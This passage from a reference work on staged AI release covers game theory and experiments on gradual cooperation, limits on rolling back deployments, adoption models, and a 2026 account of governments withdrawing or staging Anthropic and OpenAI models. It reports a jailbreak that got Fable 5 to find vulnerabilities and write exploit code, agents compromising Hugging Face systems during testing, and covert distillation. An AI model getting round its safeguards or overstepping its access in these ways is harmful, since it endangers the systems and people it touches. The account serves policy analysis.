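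Irreversibility helps because neither side can withdraw what it has already given, but it also removes the usual punishment for cheating. If one side cooperates fully at once and the other gives nothing, the first cannot take back what it gave and has nothing more to withhold. Each side therefore has to keep something in reserve, so cooperation can only rise gradually and can never reach a final level with nothing left to hold back.

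In one of their examples, a player that cooperates at level c gives the other a benefit of c per period, at a cost to itself of c²/2. Both would do best at level 1, where each earns 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. With δ at 0.8, the best path the players can sustain starts at a level of 0.4, rises to 0.5, then to about 0.56 and 0.59, and approaches 0.8 without reaching it.

At level c, a player loses about c for each extra unit of its own cooperation. The other side's matching unit is worth 1, but it arrives one period later and so counts for only δ. Once c passes δ, a further increase loses the player more than the promise of a matching increase is worth, which is why cooperation stops rising at 0.8. At that level each player earns 0.48 per period, so the permanent shortfall from full cooperation is only 4 per cent. Players lose more during the slow climb, and with later periods discounted, each gets 80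 per cent of what immediate full cooperation would have brought.

More patient parties come closer to the efficient level, but in examples like this one they never reach it. Lockwood and Thomas find that when costs and benefits stay proportional at every level of cooperation, parties that are patient enough come as close as they like to full cooperation, while less patient parties don't cooperate at all.

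These results support agreements that a party can partly withdraw from. Lockwood and Thomas also considered players who can reduce their cooperation by a small percentage each period. This lets a cheat take back a little more, but it also lets the victim retaliate more strongly, and the stronger retaliation matters more when the amount of reversibility is small. If the players are sufficiently patient, even a little reversibility lets them reach the efficient level of cooperation immediately. For AI developers, this favours exchanging things that each side can stop providing, such as delays or continuing access, over one-off disclosures.

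Some irreversible choices also help by making the agreement more valuable. Chisik (1998) studied trade agreements in which firms specialise and invest for a particular foreign partner. Those investments lose value if the agreement collapses, so each round of liberalisation makes the next one easier to sustain. Developers that built a shared testing centre, or reorganised their release schedules around joint checks, might similarly have more to lose if their agreement collapsed.

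### Gradual cooperation in the laboratory

In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) tested whether starting small helps people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. 110 students at the University of Wisconsin played 1,100 two-period games in pairs, and no two students met twice. In each period, a student could either pull x points towards themselves or push 3x points to the other student. If both pushed, each got 3x. If both pulled, each got x. If only one pushed, that student got nothing and the other got 4x. When x is 1, these are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma in the previous section.

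The two values of x always added up to 10, but the split between the periods varied at random. The table shows how often students cooperated and how many points a pair earned on average, out of a possible 20 to 60.

| Share of the stakes in period two | Cooperation in period one | Cooperation in period two | Average earnings per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
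| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Pairs earned most when the stakes were somewhat higher in the second period than in the first. Andreoni and Samuelson estimate that the best second-period stakes were 1.5 to 2 times those in the first. The gain over an even split was small, at 32.7 points against 31.2. When the second period held 90 per cent of the stakes, most students cooperated in the first period and almost none did in the second, so cooperation when little was at stake was a poor predictor of cooperation when much more was.

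Students seem to like starting small when they have the choice. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) let players set the stakes, and according to Hua and Watson's literature review, the players started small to achieve cooperation. In *Incremental approaches to establishing trust*, Kurzban, Rigdon and Wilson (2008) had one player invest in another, and compared investments that could only grow with ones that could only shrink, unrestricted ones and a single one-off investment. Players who interacted repeatedly generally cooperated more than players in the one-off game, and those with a free choice tended to build up gradually, but Kurzban and colleagues describe their results as mixed.

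The clearest support for gradual increases comes from an assurance game. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *One Step at a Time*, had groups play twelve periods in which each member either contributed a fixed amount or contributed nothing. Contributors made a profit only if everyone contributed, and otherwise lost their money. All groups faced the same high stake in the last six periods, but they reached it in different ways:

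- Groups that faced the high stake from the start succeeded in 17 per cent of cases in the final period.
- Groups that had six periods at a low stake and then a sudden jump succeeded in 33 per cent.
- Groups whose stake rose a little in each of the first six periods succeeded in 61 per cent.

Six periods at a low stake did not prepare groups well for a sudden jump, which matters for AI agreements. Ye and colleagues then mixed the players into new groups. Players from the gradual groups had learned to expect cooperation and were 12 percentage points more likely to contribute on arrival, but they became less willing when their new partners let them down.

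Starting with a few members may also help. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment by Weber in which groups that grew gradually coordinated better than groups that started large. That would favour beginning with two or three AI developers rather than all of them. But gradual change isn't always better. Ye and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Offerman and van der Veen, who used subsidies to revive cooperation after it had failed. A substantial subsidy worked better when it was introduced quickly than when it was phased in.

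These games differ from a race between developers or states in ways that mostly make cooperation easier. The students in Wisconsin earned at most $24. They saw at once what their partners had done, and an earlier betrayal never made a partner too weak to respond. The experimenters fixed the size of each stage beforehand, which nobody can do for the next advance in AI. Andreoni and Samuelson also found that students cooperated more readily when less was at stake, a reason to expect less cooperation in the later stages of a real agreement. The comparisons between treatments are more likely to carry over to AI than the percentages. The most relevant finding is that gradual increases helped much more in the assurance game than in the prisoner's dilemma.

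### Taking the early benefits and then cheating

Moving in stages may lead a dishonest party to delay cheating. It can behave well while the stakes are low, collect the benefits and a good reputation, and cheat when it has more to gain. Students often did this. In the games where both periods counted, only 26 of the 232 pairs that cooperated fully in period one did so again in period two.

That experiment is a hard test, because the second period was always the last and the victim could never respond. When more stages remain, a party that cheats loses whatever those stages would have brought. If the agreement took effect all at once, the same party could cheat on the whole amount on the first day. Staging works worst when most of the value is in the last step, because a dishonest party then has a reason to wait until that step to cheat.

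The defence also fails if a party can keep the early benefits after breaking the agreement. A developer might join to see its rivals' safety research, then launch ahead of schedule and keep what it has learned. Staging protects the rivals better if they share results a little at a time, each batch in return for another month of restraint. States face the same problem when they disclose information about military systems, and the stakes are higher because a lead may be harder to reverse.

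Moving in stages protects a government more than it protects a developer. A government that approves deployment one step at a time can always withhold the next approval, but the company can withhold its next disclosure only if the law allows it. A staged deal may therefore deter the company from cheating without stopping the government from tightening the rules once it has learned what it wanted to know.

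Small steps can help a violator in another way. Schelling points out that if the only available response is drastic, a party can advance in increments too small to provoke it. A developer limited to one per cent of users might go to 1.2 per cent, then 1.5, while its rivals hesitate to abandon the whole agreement because of half a percentage point. Schelling's remedy was to divide the threat into small steps too. A donor country that would never cut off all aid over a minor misuse of funds might credibly threaten to cut it by a small amount each time. Similarly, the rivals could announce in advance that they will match any excess, so that if one developer goes to 1.5 per cent, the others will too.

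## How much of an AI deployment can be undone?

Stages protect people only if the developer can return to an earlier one, but withdrawing a model doesn't reverse everything people have done with it. A full rollback would have to deal with access to the model, agents already at work, businesses that rely on it, other models trained on its answers, discoveries made with its help and any copies of its weights. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines a change as "practically irreversible" if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. Because people build on what they use, many effects of a deployment are easy to reverse on the first day but practically irreversible a year later.

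### Access and running agents

Access is the easiest part of a deployment to withdraw. When customers reach a model over the internet, the weights stay on the company's servers, and the company can cut everyone off by changing a setting.

In August 2025 OpenAI restored a model it had withdrawn, though not for safety reasons. On 7 August it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the model that had powered ChatGPT until then. Users disliked the new model's colder manner, and some cancelled their subscriptions. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that OpenAI gave paying users GPT-4o back within days. Chief executive Sam Altman announced the model's return on X on 12 August, according to *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (SiliconANGLE, 2025). *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025)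 reports that he later conceded OpenAI had botched the launch.

So a company can withdraw a model from a very large service and restore it within a week. It's less clear that it can keep a popular model withdrawn. OpenAI was only replacing an old product, so it had little reason to resist its customers, and it might have resisted them if the model had posed a serious danger. But the same customers would still complain, and they might not be able to see the danger. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. That is reasonable for retiring a product, but an emergency rollback can't wait for notice, so any such promise needs an exception for safety.

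An agent is harder to withdraw than a chatbot. It may have installed software, scheduled tasks or created accounts, and these can go on working after the developer cuts off the model. The effects of its past actions also remain. When OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems during testing in 2026, stopping the agents could not by itself repair those systems. People have to find each action in a log and reverse it separately, often with the help of an outsider such as a bank. An abrupt stop can also do harm, for example if an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records. A rollback plan therefore has to specify how agents should finish or hand over their work.

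### Businesses that depend on the model

A business that has built a product on a model can't switch the model off without replacing it. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) described this problem in a November report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They compared these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee had warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund its removal. The chairmen warned that if Chinese models become entrenched in the same way, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

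That warning is an analogy rather than a measurement, and the chairmen used it to argue for an American alternative. Replacing software doesn't require crews to climb radio masts, and a company that sends simple requests to a model through a standard interface may be able to switch in days. Switching is much harder for a company that has trained the model further on its own data. Cursor, a coding tool owned by SpaceX, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. To do so, it would need another base model and have to repeat much of the training and testing.

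The chairmen also found that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track, so a government that ordered their removal would not know where to look. A developer whose model runs only on its own servers at least has a list of customers, but the list doesn't show which of them could manage without the model. The developer could find out by asking important customers to keep a substitute ready and practise switching to it before they join the next stage.

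### Trained successors, discoveries and published weights

A rival can keep some of a model's abilities through distillation, in which a newer "student" model learns to replicate what an older "teacher" can do by training on its answers. This often costs much less than developing the abilities independently, as The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* explains. Withdrawing the teacher stops further copying but doesn't change the student. In July 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, the head of the White House science office said that Moonshot may have run a covert platform for large-scale distillation of American models. If any of the abilities of Moonshot's Kimi came from an American model, that model's developer could not remove them from Kimi, or from products built on Kimi such as Composer 2, by shutting down its own service.

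The risk of distillation depends more on how many answers someone can collect than on how many people have access. A developer can fairly easily watch twenty partners under contract, but a rival among a million public users could spread its questions over thousands of accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information to detect such campaigns. Detection can limit further copying but can't undo what has already been copied.

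Rolling back a deployment also does not erase what people discovered with it. In May 2026, Anthropic showed members of the House committee how its Mythos model could find vulnerabilities in software. Someone who finds a flaw with such a model still knows about it after losing access. The only remedy is for the software's maker to repair the flaw, and no equivalent repair exists for a new chemical process or a better way to train AI.

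Publishing the weights is the clearest irreversible step. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in late October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. Either company could delete its download page, but it couldn't delete the copies on other people's machines or force their owners to install a safer version. Theft of the weights has the same effect, and the developer may not notice it.

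A government could still partly control the use of a freely available model by ordering hosting companies within its territory to drop it. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, so most people would use it through such a company. The order would reduce casual use without stopping a well-equipped company, a criminal group or another state. A democratic government may struggle to go further. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, suggested that an outright American ban on freely available Chinese models could conflict with constitutional protection of speech.

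### What the option to stop is worth

Suppose a model is safe with probability 0.8, in which case releasing it gains 10, and harmful with probability 0.2, in which case releasing it loses 60. Releasing it to everyone at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4. If the developer must choose between full release and none, it should withhold the model and get 0.

Now suppose the developer can first release the model to ten per cent of users, and this trial always reveals whether the model is harmful. If the model is safe, the developer releases it to everyone and gains 10. If it is harmful, the developer withdraws it after a tenth of the damage, losing 6. The trial is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8. But if rollback fails and the harmful model spreads to everyone, the loss is 60 again and the trial is worth −4, no better than releasing at once.

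If rollback works with probability r, the trial is worth 10.8r − 4, which is positive only if r is above about 37 per cent. A trial may also miss the harm, and then the developer goes ahead with the full release. If the trial has a 60 per cent chance of exposing the harm and rollback then has a 60 per cent chance of working, the harm stops early in only 36 per cent of the cases where it exists, and the trial has a slightly negative value. A developer that overestimates its ability to withdraw a model may therefore run trials it should have refused.

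The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the value of keeping a choice open when land development is irreversible and its consequences will become clearer with time. Someone who ignores the prospect of learning more will undervalue waiting, and the amount they leave out is called quasi-option value. The OECD lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. In the example, suppose laboratory research would reveal the truth before any release. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, compared with 0 if nothing new will be learned, so the quasi-option value is 8.

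An irreversible step can still be justified. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that the value of waiting for information can be positive while the overall balance of costs and benefits still favours going ahead. If an immediate release also brought a one-off benefit of 13, perhaps by helping hospitals through an epidemic, it would be worth 9, more than waiting. A developer can likewise have good reason to publish the weights of a model that is too weak to do much damage.

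Rivals reduce the value of a trial. If a competitor takes 3 of the possible gain of 10 while the developer tests a safe model, the trial is worth 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 6 = 4.4 instead of 6.8. If the competitor releases an equally harmful system to everyone, the trial no longer protects society, which suffers the loss of 60 however careful the first developer is. A developer's option to stop is worth most when its competitors keep theirs too, so developers have a reason to agree on stages with each other as well as to adopt them alone.

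### The case for slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one, such as AI, that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, each sector using it has some chance of being unable to switch back. In their example, secondary schools might be unable to stop pupils using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

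In their model, a sector should adopt the new technology once

immediate gain > μ × λ × η × (loss from being stuck after a disaster)

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Every year without a disaster lowers μ, so sectors adopt the technology one after another, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe.

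In the main numerical example, the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent. The chance of a disaster is 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming has fallen from 20 to about 8 per cent, and only the safest sectors should have switched. Full adoption takes about 40 years.

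If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement surprisingly slows adoption, for two reasons. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with capability, so a disaster involving a more powerful technology is worse. Rapid growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. The second effect is especially strong here because their discount rate, 4 per cent a year, is barely above the growth rate, so the 60-year figure shouldn't be read as a forecast.

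In the model, cutting η from 50 to 10 per cent, with the main example's other numbers unchanged, reduces the time to full adoption from about 40 years to a little over 20. If η were zero, each sector should adopt the technology as soon as it worked better than the old one, despite the 20 per cent chance of disaster, because everyone could switch back at once. Work on making deployments reversible could therefore justify faster deployment, which may interest companies that see safety measures only as a delay.

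Without regulation, companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxes on use, or a "regulatory sandbox" that lets low-risk sectors adopt freely while high-risk sectors wait. A ladder that counts only users doesn't distinguish between high-risk and low-risk sectors, since one per cent of users could include every operator of a power grid.

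### What if people learn only by deploying?

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence of danger arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They justify this simplification by arguing that people can often recognise misuse before a technology is widespread, but they accept that early adoption might help people learn. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite. The model has two periods, and the chance of discovering in the first that a system is harmful equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

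With the numbers from the earlier example, this can reverse the advice. Suppose the gain of 10 or the loss of 60 recurs in each period, and the second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first. A ten per cent trial has only a ten per cent chance of exposing a harmful model. If nothing goes wrong, a full release is still too risky, because it would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.18 × 60 = −2.8. The developer therefore stops, having lost 0.4 on average and learned almost nothing. A full release at the start loses 4 on average in the first period but shows whether the model is safe. The developer then continues only if it is, so the total is −4 + 0.9 × 8 = 3.2, which makes immediate full release the best plan.

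That result requires a working rollback. If nobody can reverse adoption, a full release is worth −4 − 0.9 × 4 = −7.6, and the best choice is not to release. Gans finds that even irreversible partial adoption can be worthwhile if the planner is only mildly pessimistic. If the possible loss were 45 instead of 60, the best first step would be to release to about 44 per cent, for an expected gain of about 0.7.

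The two models reach different conclusions because they assume different things about how much a small trial can reveal. Fisher and Hanemann discussed the same question in 1985. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether a site holds oil, but biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought research without development was often possible. Even where it wasn't, they added, much depended on how quickly further development stopped yielding new information.

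The AI harms that are slowest to appear are also likely to be the hardest to reverse, because schools and businesses may depend on the system by the time the harms are visible. A one-per-cent stage is very informative about rare accidental faults like the one in the ladder example, but it may miss effects that develop as people adapt to the system. Gans points out that laboratory tests are likely to miss these effects too. For example, generative AI may demotivate students by making assessment harder, but may also give them new ways to learn over time. Similarly, a social media algorithm can look harmless until it changes how people behave.

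In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommended running small-scale experiments while damage can still be limited, instead of pausing. His formal model supports that advice only when an experiment reveals more than its share of the harm. Developers can make this more likely by choosing trial users who resemble the people most at risk, rather than a random one per cent.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model, in which use of a technology can grow but never shrink. A regulator limits how far a company may expand in each period and adjusts the limit as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how much it cares about harm to others. Under their assumptions, it is also the only policy with this guarantee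 that the regulator would still want to carry out later, which makes it easier for a company to believe. But they model one company and a regulator with the power to enforce its limit, and no regulator has that power over both American and Chinese developers.

### Reversible in fact or on paper

In the four-step ladder from the start of this reference, a safety officer could order a rollback from any step, but what that order could achieve depends on the step. The last row adds publishing the weights, which the ladder did not include.

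| Step | What a rollback can reverse | What it leaves behind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff access; agents on the company's own systems | Research results, including designs for the next model | Reversible as a product, but the gain in capability stays |
| Twenty vetted partners | Nearly all access; most agents' work, if partners keep logs | Discoveries; answers that a partner has copied | Reversible in fact, if partners keep a substitute ready |
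| One per cent of users | Access for a million people | Distilled copies; some completed actions | Mostly reversible for the first weeks |
| Everyone | Access, at the risk of a revolt by users | Dependent businesses; changed habits; distilled copies | Increasingly reversible only on paper |
| Published weights | The developer's own download page | Every copy that others have made | Irreversible |

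These verdicts apply only while the weights are secure. If someone steals them during internal use, the last row applies, even though the developer has taken none of the steps in between.

A rollback protects the public best at the two middle steps, where few people depend on the model and the developer can still reach all of them. It does much less to reassure a rival, who worries about what the developer has already gained in-house. An agreement between competitors needs its strictest checks before internal use begins and before anyone publishes weights, because a rollback cannot undo a mistake at either point.

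## What happened when governments staged, stopped or reversed AI deployments?

In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models and persuaded OpenAI to launch its next one in stages. Officials were responding to possible misuse rather than actual damage, and they had no established procedure for either step. Regulators in Utah, California and the European Union have clearer powers, but they either handle easier cases or have less experience using those powers.

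### A voluntary review with a secret threshold

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capabilities exceed a certain threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spy agency, uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it "to other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

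The order puts the 30 days between internal use and release to the first vetted partners. Some news reports placed them a step later, before public release. The order's timing is early enough to protect outsiders from a dangerous model, but the developer may already have been using it internally for months.

The order contains no rule for what happens if reviewers find a serious problem. Under its terms, the review section does not authorize compulsory licensing or advance approval. That wording did not affect the government's powers under other laws, and officials used one of those powers ten days later.

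### From launch to shutdown in four days

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, and Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, went to the public. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and met no objection. Multiple sources in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said officials had made clear that the launch would be the first test of the new order.

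On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies contacted officials.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything.

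At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, even foreign employees in its own offices. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fable users lost access by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick had used export law in a way nobody had tried before. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also held for years that using software over the internet is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to let it regulate such access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and members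 of Congress asked the department to identify its legal authority, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). Anthropic could hardly wait for a court to rule, because the department had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" in its own letter, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

The choice of law also made the rollback needlessly broad. The reported flaw was in Fable 5's safeguards, but the order took Mythos 5 away from the partners who were using it to defend networks. On the four-step ladder, a safety officer who found a flaw in a public model's safeguards could limit that model to the vetted partners again, which an order based on nationality couldn't do.

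### Was the flaw serious enough?

Anthropic complied but objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It did not think a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, whereas a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic argued that narrow jailbreaks work against every developer's safeguards, and that applying the same standard to everyone would therefore stop nearly all new releases.

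Suppose, for illustration, that testers find some jailbreak in 95 of every 100 new models, but a universal one in only 5. Recalling a model over any jailbreak would remove 95 models, most of them no more dangerous than what attackers already have. Limiting recalls to universal jailbreaks would reduce that number to 5, but would miss a narrow jailbreak that enables catastrophic harm.

Anthropic later tested the technique on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outside experts also took its side.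 Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, thought the response was out of proportion to the findings, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

Officials gave a different account of the danger. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. One official told Axios that no other company's model had reached Mythos's level. Administration officials told FOX Business that the workaround had unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic flatly denies this.

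The government may also have had a reason largely unrelated to Amazon's findings. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported concern that a Chinese group had obtained access to Mythos, though it was unclear which group or how. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would not address that concern, because a rival could try to copy abilities that those models lack. The eventual remedy, a better filter on Fable 5, would not address it either.

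On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about the flaw. It named the models that could do the same thing, while the government published neither its order nor its evidence. Officials have a stronger case on procedure, because a developer with a newly launched product should not be the only judge of whether a flaw in it is minor. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

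### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came back

Mythos 5 returned first. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide the model without a licence to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (quoted in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Axios, 2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

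The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 restricted to a limited group, as it had at launch, and continued negotiating with the government over which other partners could have access. Vetted organisations regained access before the public did, which is the order a cautious developer would follow in a release.

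Anthropic had meanwhile changed its safeguards by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

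Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff helping officials test both. It promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and nobody has published a list of conditions for restoring the models. Other developers therefore can't tell whether the new classifier would have been enough or whether the promises were also required.

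The developers drew one practical lesson. Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score:

- how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone else could find it

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. A shared scale could give governments an agreed point at which to act, but the companies it would apply to are writing it.

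### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

On 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of partners first. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and one for science policy. The order against Anthropic had come from the Commerce Department, and companies were unsure who was in charge.

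OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June. Mint, citing Bloomberg, reported that about twenty partners would have access at first. Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the strongest version had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack by itself, which put it below the highest level of cyber risk on OpenAI's own scale. OpenAI still favoured strong safeguards and a phased release because tests can't anticipate every use. It objected to making the government's control of access permanent, arguing that this would keep the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and the people who defend networks. Altman thought extensive safety testing was reasonable, but wrote on X that he didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers",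 as TechCentral reported.

CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared a broad launch, but a White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began.

Both companies faced a delay of two to three weeks, but OpenAI's did much less damage because no customer had to stop using a model it already relied on. This is a good argument for checking models before launch. But the government never published the test that GPT-5.6 had to pass to move from twenty partners to everyone. And although OpenAI was legally free to refuse, it made its decision less than two weeks after the same government shut down its main rival's best models.

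### The review since August

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline, but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The threshold for covered models is classified, and officials share it only with developers and researchers they choose.

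Smaller companies suspect that the framework will favour the largest. A source told Fortune (2026) that only a handful of firms attended the briefing, and developers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. According to reports cited by Fortune, the framework covers only closed models. If so, a developer could publish the weights of a powerful model without review, even though publishing weights is the step that is hardest to reverse.

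The NSA has taken a leading role in reviewing AI models. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in late August that the agency's deputy director would not name the participating companies. One of them was OpenAI, which submitted GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber risk on OpenAI's own scale. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman called the review productive and said that although it was voluntary, "we of course did it". OpenAI then released the model to businesses first, so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems before wider release, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

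Astra's launch suggests that staged release can become routine, at least for OpenAI. Outsiders still can't check whether the review is strict or whether officials treat companies equally. The voluntary White House Accord that followed in September did not turn the review into law.

Anthropic has since proposed its own draft bill, described in Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. To block one, the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model.

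Amazon's findings, as Anthropic describes them, would fall far short of that threshold. The bill would protect companies from a 90-minute ultimatum, but it might protect them too much, because a judge could find it hard to call a danger imminent if it grows slowly as a model improves or depends on what a foreign army may do later. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considered the draft reasonable but weaker than a competing bill in the House of Representatives.

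### What the episode did to trust

A senior official told FOX Business that the dispute had created a lack of trust in Anthropic because the company had not taken the government's concerns seriously. Anthropic had as much reason to lose trust in the government, which did not object when Anthropic gave notice of the launch but issued an ultimatum three days after the models were released.

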